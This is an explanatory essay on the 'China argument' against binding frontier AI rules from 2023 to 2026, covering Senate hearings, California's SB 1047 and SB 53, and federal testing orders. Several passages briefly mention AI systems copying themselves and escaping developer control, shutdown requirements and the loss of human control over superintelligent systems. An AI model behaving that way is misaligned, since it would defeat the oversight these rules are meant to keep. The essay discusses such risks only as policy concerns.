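# Competition with China as an argument against binding frontier AI rules, 2023 to 2026

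## What the argument claims, and which rules it was aimed at

The China argument is the claim that binding domestic rules on artificial intelligence (AI) would make the United States or its allies lose their leadership in the technology, to China's benefit. A binding rule is a legal duty enforced by penalties or court orders, unlike a company's voluntary promise. From 2023 to 2026, opponents of such rules used the argument in Washington, in American state capitals and in Brussels. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing in 2025, he said that America would beat China by out-innovating it and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri collects many similar statements from politicians and the largest AI companies.

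The technology industry had turned to much the same argument against antitrust action before lawmakers took up AI models in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook, which he headed, would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple and Google, made a national-security case against a set of antitrust bills. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, documented both episodes and pointed out that Beijing was meanwhile tightening antitrust enforcement against its own leading companies.

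### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Most of the rules in dispute apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute because nobody knows what a model can do until it has been built and tested, so lawmakers used training compute instead, the total number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used 10^25 operations or more.

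Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to perform 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using this measure. Training compute tracks capability through scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors fall as its training grows. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. The figure also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. But compute is only a rough guide to capability and an even less reliable guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Heim and Koessler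 therefore want to use the threshold as a first filter to identify which developers' models deserve a closer look, and to choose safeguards after later evaluation.

Several bills have nonetheless used the number 10^26. California Assembly's *SB 1047* analyses an earlier bill that included it and added a training cost of more than $100 million as a second test. A Utah bill and a federal one used it too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such a threshold matters to the China argument because it covers only a handful of very rich developers, the companies whose speed decides whether the United States leads.

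### What the rules would require

Suppose a developer has finished training a frontier model and plans to release it in March.

Licensing means that a company needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. To release one, it submits test results to an agency and cannot release the model until the agency approves it. Pre-release testing, in which a government or an approved body examines a model, amounts to licensing only if the release depends on the result.

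Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which courts enforce through damages, civil penalties or orders. It does not change a model's release date. If a company releases a model in March and a criminal uses it in July to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital or the state's attorney general can sue. The amount the company pays depends on the harm and on whether it took the care that the law requires. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined liability with duties that began before training.

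A transparency duty requires a developer to publish safety policies, report incidents or disclose test results, but the developer can release a model without anyone's approval. The company in the example posts its documents in March and releases the model the same day. SB 53 is the clearest example of such a duty. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The bill sets no particular standard for any of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the approach "very light-touch" and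 records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines whose rules a developer must follow but creates no duties itself. If Congress barred the states from requiring incident reports, a company would stop filing them in California, and would file them in Washington only if Congress had also created a federal duty to do so. The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Floor preemption is milder because it sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would as introduced have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that turns the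 same clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The four premises

Spelled out, the China argument against any such rule has four premises:

1. Binding rules slow the developers they bind.
2. Chinese developers would not be slowed as much.
3. The delay is large enough to cost the lead, the distance between the best American and the best Chinese models.
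4. Losing the lead is worse than the harm the rules would prevent.

The conclusion that the country should do without the rule depends on all of these premises. If the rule slows nobody, China gains nothing from it. If Chinese developers lose as much time to their own government's rules, the gap between the two countries doesn't change. If the delay is shorter than the lead, American developers are still ahead when it ends. And a country that judged losing its lead to be the smaller harm could knowingly accept that loss.

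Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American lead is six months and a rule delays American developers by two months. The lead falls to four months if Chinese developers face no delay, and to five if Chinese rules delay them by one month. This one-off delay need not grow if a company trains its next model while it waits for permission to release the current one. But a rule that slowed American progress by a tenth would shorten the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years, provided that Chinese developers kept to the old American pace. Premise 3 therefore depends on both the size of the delay at one release and whether the delay repeats.

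Supporters can fall back on the weaker and more plausible claim that a rule makes losing the lead more likely. The argument then succeeds if *p* × *L* is greater than *H*, where *p* is the increase in the probability of losing the lead, *L* is the harm from losing it and *H* is the expected harm that the rule would prevent. If *L* is large enough, a very small *p* will do, which is why the argument depends so heavily on claims about the stakes. President Trump's version of such a claim, in September 2026, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that remark, but also argues that a race could end with people losing control of systems far more intelligent than themselves. If a rule makes that less likely, *H* may be enormous too. Premise 4 compares two large and uncertain quantities, so a high estimate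 of one is not enough to establish it.

Public statements seldom contain all four premises. In January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He was saying that the order slowed American developers and that Chinese developers were free of such limits, and he took the other premises for granted. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, addressed the stakes in 2023, telling the Senate that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries with other values. Abiri quotes both men. Yet Anthropic supported SB 53 two years later, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Someone can believe that the American lead matters a great deal and still support a rule they expect to reduce that lead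 only slightly.

### Abiri's three assumptions

In 2023 the newsletter Navigating AI Risks reduced the argument to two questions: whether regulation is desirable given its effect on innovation, and whether the United States is on course to keep its lead. Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the argument. He calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and lists three assumptions that must all hold for it to make sense.

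Abiri's "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of unregulated development produces a technological lead that rivals cannot quickly close. The "low drag" assumption is that licensing, mandatory testing or disclosure takes enough time or money to matter in the race, so removing such rules makes a country meaningfully faster. The label is confusing because the assumption is that rules create high drag. "Net strategic benefit", which Abiri also calls net security benefit, is the assumption that reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than fast, lightly governed deployment takes away.

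Low drag corresponds to premise 1 and much of premise 3. Premise 2 also belongs there, because Abiri discusses China's own regulations under the same heading, but the evidence for it concerns what Chinese law requires rather than what compliance costs an American company. Net strategic benefit corresponds to premise 4.

The durable lead has no exact counterpart among the four premises, but it shows a tension between two of them. A thin lead makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, because a short delay is enough to lose it, but makes premise 4 harder, because a lead that rivals would soon have closed anyway is worth less. Abiri takes rapid Chinese catch-up as a reason to keep safety rules, since dropping them would trade lasting protection for a few months' advantage. A defender of the argument can take the same catch-up as a reason to avoid even a month's delay. They disagree about how much a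 brief lead is worth, and Abiri concedes that the trade might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

### Why the kind of rule might matter

Abiri's low drag assumption groups licensing, testing mandates and disclosure rules together. There is reason to consider them separately, because they would slow a developer in different ways.

A licensing agency can block a release, and it sets the length of the wait, which a company cannot shorten much by hiring more staff. Premises 1 and 3 therefore look strongest for licensing. Liability doesn't block a release, but it adds a cost whose size nobody knows on the day of release. A cautious company may respond by testing for longer or dropping the product. Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter that favoured regulation, accepted that badly designed rules could lead companies to abandon harmless work for fear of legal trouble.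 A disclosure duty mainly adds paperwork, and some of it already exists, since the legislature's findings in SB 53 state that the major developers had voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks. Navigating AI Risks expected reporting and transparency requirements to have a minimal effect on the pace of research. If that is right, premise 1 barely holds for these requirements and premise 3 fails.

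One would therefore expect the China argument to have been strongest against licensing, weaker against liability and weakest against transparency. This hypothesis about the record from 2023 to 2026 could be wrong for several reasons. A licence that an agency grants within a week causes less delay than a lawsuit. Disclosure laws can also require more than documents. Under SB 53, as the text in AGORA shows, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a careless promise becomes a legal obligation. Published details might also help Chinese competitors even if disclosure doesn't delay the developer, though the act allows companies to redact trade secrets and information that touches national security.

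Premise 4 may lead to the opposite conclusion. A licence that can keep a dangerous model off the market probably prevents more harm than a published report, so the rule that slows development the most may also be the one most worth the delay.

Politicians and lobbyists do not choose their arguments for logical fit alone. According to Heim and Koessler, the Biden order that Sacks attacked required developers above a compute threshold to notify the government and share their safety test results. That is much closer to a reporting duty than to a licence. When used to support preemption, the argument becomes a reason to pass a federal law, and its strength depends on what the displaced state laws would have required.

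### Two arguments that often travel with it

Opponents of AI rules also say that compliance is hardest for start-ups, which have few lawyers and little money. This argument concerns competition within a country and would hold even if China had no AI industry. Lawmakers can address it with an exemption, as California did when it reserved SB 53's heaviest duties for developers above both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue. The exemption does not address the China argument, because the duties still apply to the companies whose speed determines the lead.

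The complaint about fifty conflicting state laws is also separate from the China argument. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that demand age verification while restricting the personal data a company could use for it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA had counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. It estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) cautioned that this figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. A single strict national law would resolve the complaint about conflicting state laws, but the China argument would still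 count against that law if it slowed American developers.

In practice, speakers combine the two arguments. In a March 2025 submission to the White House that Abiri quotes, OpenAI said that a patchwork of state rules risked "bogging down innovation" and undermining America's leading position. It also warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. OpenAI used the patchwork as premise 1 and the rivalry with China to show what was at stake. The best clue to which argument a speaker is relying on is often the remedy they would accept, whether that is an exemption for small firms, one national rulebook however strict, or no binding rule at all.

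## Licensing and pre-release testing in US federal debates

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee opened a series of hearings on AI rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the senators to create a licensing agency. Later that morning, he warned that regulation could slow American companies enough to let China move faster. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows how he reconciled the proposal with the warning.

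### Altman's proposal and his warning

In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above the threshold and could take the licence away. Safety standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit compliance. This is licensing in the strict sense, because a developer could not release a model that failed.

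Altman wanted few companies to need the licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where a law should draw the line, Altman answered that training compute would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He proposed a different framework for small companies, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, which he intended for the far more powerful systems he expected on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

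When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with such an agency, Altman said that America had to keep leading. He warned against slowing American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress", and against imposing a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Welch then compared the scheme to nuclear power, where building a reactor requires a licence, and Altman said he thought it was "a great analogy".

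In 2023, Altman treated the delay a binding rule might cause as a problem to solve through the rule's design. In that answer, he did not estimate how long a licence would take or how far ahead American companies were, and he continued to support licensing. Senator Lindsey Graham, who also wanted licensing, thought Chinese research called for wider rules because no system of control would be quite right unless it addressed China. Altman agreed that the controls needed global effect.

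The delay a licence would cause depends partly on how long the developer would have tested the model anyway. He testified that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4, then its best model, between finishing and releasing it. If government examiners had worked alongside the company during those months, they might have added little to the wait. The same examination would delay a company far more if it tested its own models for only two weeks.

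Other people at the hearing had doubts about a new agency for reasons unrelated to China. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators and feared that setting up a new body would delay action on present harms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favoured a safety review like the one for new medicines, but he warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator or the rules end up shutting out smaller rivals. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies were usually captured and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said that companies would easily outmanoeuvre an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. He mentioned China as a security threat but put off discussing it.

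### A reply in *Foreign Affairs*

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, quoted and answered Altman's sentence about China in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article written with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. They accepted that a crackdown that crippled American companies while Chinese ones flourished would harm the United States, but they denied that this was realistic.

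They mainly disputed the second and third premises, that Chinese developers would be slowed less and that the delay would lose the United States its lead. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's large language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Chinese developers also relied on American hardware. Among the Chinese models the three had examined, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese-made chips. Beijing's rules were already demanding, and an April 2023 draft would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training material. On these figures, an American rule that delayed developers by a few months would still have left the United States well ahead.

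The three authors also compared Chinese laboratories, which reproduced and adapted research published abroad, to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If the leaders slowed down, the follower would probably slow down too, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Rivals also cannot use or study a model while its developer is holding it back for testing.

The estimate of a two- or three-year lag has not lasted. Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in June 2026 in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up before American companies regained some of their advantage. The 2023 reply now depends on Chinese regulation and the slipstream argument. That argument was about laboratories that were far behind, and it would apply less well to companies that had nearly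 caught up and were producing more of their own ideas.

### Schumer's speech and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer set out his approach to AI legislation in a speech in Washington in June 2023. He called it SAFE Innovation, after security, accountability, democratic foundations, explainability and innovation. Schumer put innovation first and proposed expert forums to prepare legislation. He did not propose a licensing scheme, so his approach could not have stopped a model's release. He cited China as a reason to write rules, arguing that if the United States did not set norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party might get ahead and set them instead.

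Blumenthal and Hawley went further in September with a framework for a law. The first of its five pillars, as listed by the Georgetown research centre CSET, was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Hawley was now endorsing a new regulator, though four months earlier he had predicted that the industry would capture one. The framework also included his alternative, which was to let people sue AI companies over harms such as breaches of privacy. *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, pointed out that this could produce a wave of lawsuits.

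According to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, companies that developed sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, would have had to register with an oversight body. The licence would have required them to manage risks and comply with audits. This was the most forceful federal proposal of 2023, because the body could have stopped a release by refusing a licence. But it was an outline, and it didn't specify which failures would make a developer lose its licence or how long the body could take to decide.

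The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had a separate pillar for China, covering national security and international competition. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) lists its contents as export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on transferring technology to adversary nations. The senators wanted to protect the American lead by restricting what China could obtain, and they saw no conflict between that aim and licensing American companies. Someone who accepts the China argument could reply that export controls slow China whether or not Congress requires licences, so the American lead would be even longer without licensing. That is correct as far as it goes, but it leaves open whether the extra time is worth more than the harm licensing would prevent.

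Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). A year later, AGORA still listed the framework as an unenacted proposal.

### What Leach found in six hearings

The May 2023 hearing was one of six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony, to see how the technology industry shaped what senators believed about AI. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on the shared ideas she found.

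Industry was well represented at the hearings, but Leach's figures are inconsistent. She writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels eight of them only "Tech Industry". Several others had a second label or a past job in the industry. Marcus counts as both an academic and an industry figure, and Toner, who testified at the last hearing, as an academic formerly in industry.

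Leach found that witnesses and senators repeatedly described AI as immensely beneficial, as inevitable, and as bound up with American values and interests, a theme she calls "AI nationalism". Her examples include William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who said the government had to balance concerns about security and misuse against keeping the American lead. His statement comes close to the fourth premise, that losing the lead is worse than the harm the rules would prevent. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would carry the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

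The theme covers much more than the China argument. Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects fake media, advised the senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. He used China as an example of too much control, whereas the China argument depends on Chinese developers being freer than American ones. Leach also includes Altman's remark that new laws should not stop small companies from innovating, which concerns domestic competition. She does not quote Altman's warning to Welch, the plainest statement of the China argument at that hearing.

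Leach criticises the industry for calling AI inevitable while also treating it as so fragile that it could survive only the lightest rules. These claims contradict each other if both are about the technology itself. Someone who makes the China argument can avoid the contradiction by saying that the technology will arrive in any case, but that a bad rule might destroy American leadership in it.

Her method can show that speakers talked this way and that senators took it up. She writes that speakers used the argument "frequently", but did not count how often they used it against licensing, liability or disclosure. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, where frontier licensing was barely at issue. The study therefore cannot show whether the argument had more effect on one kind of rule than on another.

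### From licensing to voluntary tests

Altman had changed sides by May 2025. When senators asked how prior government approval would affect America's chances in a global AI race, he called it "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). He had once wanted a licensing agency that would avoid harming those chances, but he now treated that risk as a reason to oppose prior approval. His shift might reflect a narrower lead over China, OpenAI's commercial interests, or the change of government that Tech Brew pointed out.

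Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, moved from an outline to a bill. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to take part and hand over information on request. A company that released a model without complying would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

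The bill could therefore have stopped a release by a company that refused to cooperate, but a developer that submitted a model for testing could have released it even if it did badly. This made testing before release compulsory without requiring a licence. The bill also required the department to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might have been stricter. Like Schumer, the sponsors treated foreign rivals as a reason to regulate, and they listed foreign adversaries' use of AI as a weapon among the dangers to be tested for.

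The next attempt was an executive order on testing powerful new models before their release, which President Trump was due to sign in May 2026. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a slightly reduced version in response to the cybersecurity risks of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. It created a voluntary programme in which the government tests a model 30 days before release, compared with 90 days in the cancelled draft.

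The signed order could not stop a release, because a company can decline to join a voluntary programme. The cancelled one probably couldn't have either, since Sheehan describes the two as nearly the same and mentions only the number of days as a difference. Yet here the person with the power to decide gave China as the objection. The 2023 licensing framework, which could have kept a model off the market, never reached a vote. This is the reverse of the expectation that the China argument would weigh most heavily on licensing, which could have restricted developers more.

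Trump's decision is easier to defend if "voluntary" is not taken literally. The federal government buys AI systems and can put pressure on the companies that build them, so a developer might not feel free to refuse. The cut from 90 days to 30 saved two months per model for a developer that joined and would otherwise have released immediately. Two months is a serious loss if the US lead over China is only a matter of months. But a developer that already spent three months on its own tests might have lost no time under either version, and OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4. Trump's remark explains the cancellation but not why the final figure was 30 days, which may have come out of bargaining over other concerns.

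Sheehan thinks the objection was factually wrong, because Chinese developers had caught up despite already facing compulsory tests far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order. He attributes this mostly to capital, research talent and computing power, which he thinks matter much more than policy. He grants that some proposed rules would burden companies with paperwork without reducing risk, but he does not count the order among them. He argues that much of what was seriously discussed in Washington would only check claims that the companies already make about their models.

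In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord promising to "self-police" their development of AI, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so only the company itself can stop a release under it. Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI. Fear of losing the US lead in AI had held up his order in May, but it did not keep him from signing the accord. Altman had also asked for independent audits in 2023, as his third proposal after first calling for a licensing agency.

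## Liability and duties before training: California's SB 1047

Congress never voted on licensing frontier models. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take safety measures before training a model and let the state's attorney general sue those who didn't. Developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, pointed out that Sam Altman had recommended licensing and that SB 1047 asked for less. Two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give the votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

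### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) could also create a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model on that scale took on the duties itself.

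The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The bill's examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight also counted if they caused damage on that scale. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

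Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who usually work for a state. The developer also had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, review it every year and publish a version with trade secrets and sensitive details removed.

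Before releasing the model, the bill required the developer to assess whether it could cause or help to cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill prohibited a release that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer made that judgement itself and didn't need the state's approval. It had up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.

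Other checks would have continued while the model was in use. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned and could let a thief run it.

If a developer broke these rules, the attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for a later one. For a model that cost just over $100 million to train, a first penalty could reach about $10 million. The attorney general could also ask for a court order, damages and punitive damages. The bill did not cap either kind of damages.

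Because the bill had no waiting period, it could have slowed a developer only by requiring safety work that the developer would otherwise have skipped, or by making it hold back a model for fear of a lawsuit. The length of either delay would have depended on what the company already did and how clearly it could tell what "reasonable care" meant. Courts would have had to consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That would have given some protection to a developer that kept up with its rivals, though none of these considerations would have been conclusive.

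### The August 2024 amendments

An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general sue a company for negligence even if no disaster had occurred. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic argued such legal obligations would stifle innovation. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Anthropic proposed in a letter of 23 July that the bill instead hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused.

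The Assembly's appropriations committee made several concessions in mid-August. It dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a board to oversee thresholds and audits, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that developers no longer had to certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury, and that they had to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models wouldn't create harm. The new standard was easier to meet because a careful developer could satisfy it even if harm followed. The audit requirement became stricter, however, because the final text started audits in 2026 rather than 2028, the date in an earlier set of amendments described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer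 Protection Committee.

News reports overstated how much the amendments limited lawsuits before harm occurred. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, though the state could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. But the final text allowed civil penalties for violations that caused injury, death, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. A court order required neither such harm nor an imminent risk.

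Suppose a developer released a covered model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody was hurt. Under the bill's text before August, the attorney general could have sued for negligence. Under the final text, the attorney general could have sought a court order requiring the developer to comply, but could have won a penalty only by showing that the failure to test created an imminent danger.

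The amendments made it less likely that a developer would pay for a mistake that harmed nobody, which weakened the argument that fear of lawsuits would slow American companies. Anthropic, which would have had to follow the bill, announced measured support for it. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, that Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed.

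### Opponents who warned of foreign rivals

Of nine letters and op-eds that opponents wrote between March and September 2024, three named China. The nine include pieces by the opposition's main industry groups and its most active member of Congress, but they are not a random sample.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, centred his early September op-ed on China. Khosla Ventures published it under the title *How a California bill could have national implications*. He described AI as a race that would decide whose values dominated the century, and he objected to the bill's requirements before training and deployment. He wrote that advanced AI in Chinese hands was a much larger risk than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". This is a version of premise 4, that losing the lead is worse than the harm a rule would prevent. But the bill covered weapons, cyberattacks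 and serious crimes, which do not require sentient AI, so Khosla was comparing China with a danger the bill did not address. His opening paragraphs gave no estimate of how long the requirements would delay anyone. He also thought the federal government should lead on AI safety, and praised President Biden's executive order.

Doug Kelly, who headed the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, tied the argument to liability more directly. In *States Play a Critical Role in America's AI Success* (Kelly, 2024), he warned that heavy liabilities, slower work on open models and uncertainty for investors could give China an advantage. He wrote that Beijing was investing $1.4 trillion in future technologies and that Chinese hackers stole $500 billion in technology and trade secrets from the United States each year. Neither figure measures how much SB 1047 would have slowed an American developer.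 If the figure for theft is even roughly right, it supports the bill's security duty, which would have made it harder for China to catch up by stealing a model.

OpenAI (2024) named China once in its 21 August letter to Wiener, writing that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". It also predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but offered no data on either effect and relied partly on a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. It objected to particular provisions only because state bodies would enforce them, and it thought federal agencies should handle weapons risks. OpenAI therefore used China to argue for federal rules in place of state ones. A federal law with the same duties would have met its objection to state enforcement but slowed American developers just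 as much.

Two industry letters came close to the China argument without naming the country. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition that included CCIA and TechNet, warned that the bill would give other countries a chance to dominate AI, and that those countries might not follow the same rules. It attributed this risk to the shutdown requirement, liability for misuse by others, and a duty on large data centres to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The Chamber claimed that the customer checks might drive business away from American cloud providers, but it didn't show that any customer planned to leave. Its main figure, that California housed 35 of the 50 leading AI companies, indicates how much the state had to lose but not how likely the loss was.

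The same letter said that developers would have to guarantee how others used their models and would be "automatically liable" for any harm that followed. This was wrong, because the final text had already replaced the required assurances with a duty of reasonable care. The coalition had a better point when it asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out a later catastrophe. No court had answered that question, and the uncertainty might have led a cautious legal department to delay a release.

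The other letter came from two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). SIIA and CTA (2024) argued that American innovators would struggle to keep their international edge under "perpetually uncertain liability", and that the bill would push users toward less safe foreign models. Of these texts, theirs linked liability to the American lead most explicitly. They supported this link by saying that nobody yet had standards for measuring the risk that someone would misuse a frontier model. If so, a developer could not know how much testing was enough, which is a real reason to expect delay, though they did not estimate how long the delay would be.

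### Start-ups, open models and California's economy

The other letters made different arguments. The industry association Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote in March that liability for what third parties did with a model could halt the development of covered models. It objected to an early version of the bill that required developers to judge a model's safety before training, when they could hardly know what it would be able to do. If the prediction had been right, it would have been a very strong argument that the United States would lose its lead under the bill. But the association did not mention China in its letter. It argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies and hurt start-ups, and its evidence was about California's place in the industry.

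The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) also focused on small businesses, which it said would lose access to open models. The Chamber objected that the bill would duplicate federal work, and cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI would add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. That estimate covers all generative AI, and the Chamber gave no figure for how much of it SB 1047 would put at risk.

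A coalition of eight groups, including the R Street Institute and Chamber of Progress, used Europe as its foreign example. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) argued that European technology laws had chilled innovation and that California should not copy them. The coalition mainly objected that the bill regulated how companies developed models when it should have punished people who misused them. It pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It also expected the cost threshold to be hard to apply, because large buyers of cloud computing negotiate their own prices, which would make an average market price difficult to establish.

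Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, came closest to the China argument among this group. In her letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she warned of a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI". She tied this to two provisions, arguing that liability for misuse would make developers stop releasing open models and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. She offered more evidence than most opponents, including a federal report that advised against restricting open models at that time and Meta's decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe because of European rules. Meta's decision shows that a company may keep a product out of a market whose rules it dislikes, but not that the rules slowed its training. The US lead over China depends on how quickly companies can build better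 models.

Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call (2024) quoted their complaint that developers could not completely control what users did with a model, and reported their concern for open-source software. ALEC Action (2024), a conservative advocacy group, had claimed in June that the bill would undermine America's position as the global leader in AI, and had also objected to holding developers liable for the actions of others. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development, complained that start-ups would lose access to advanced models.

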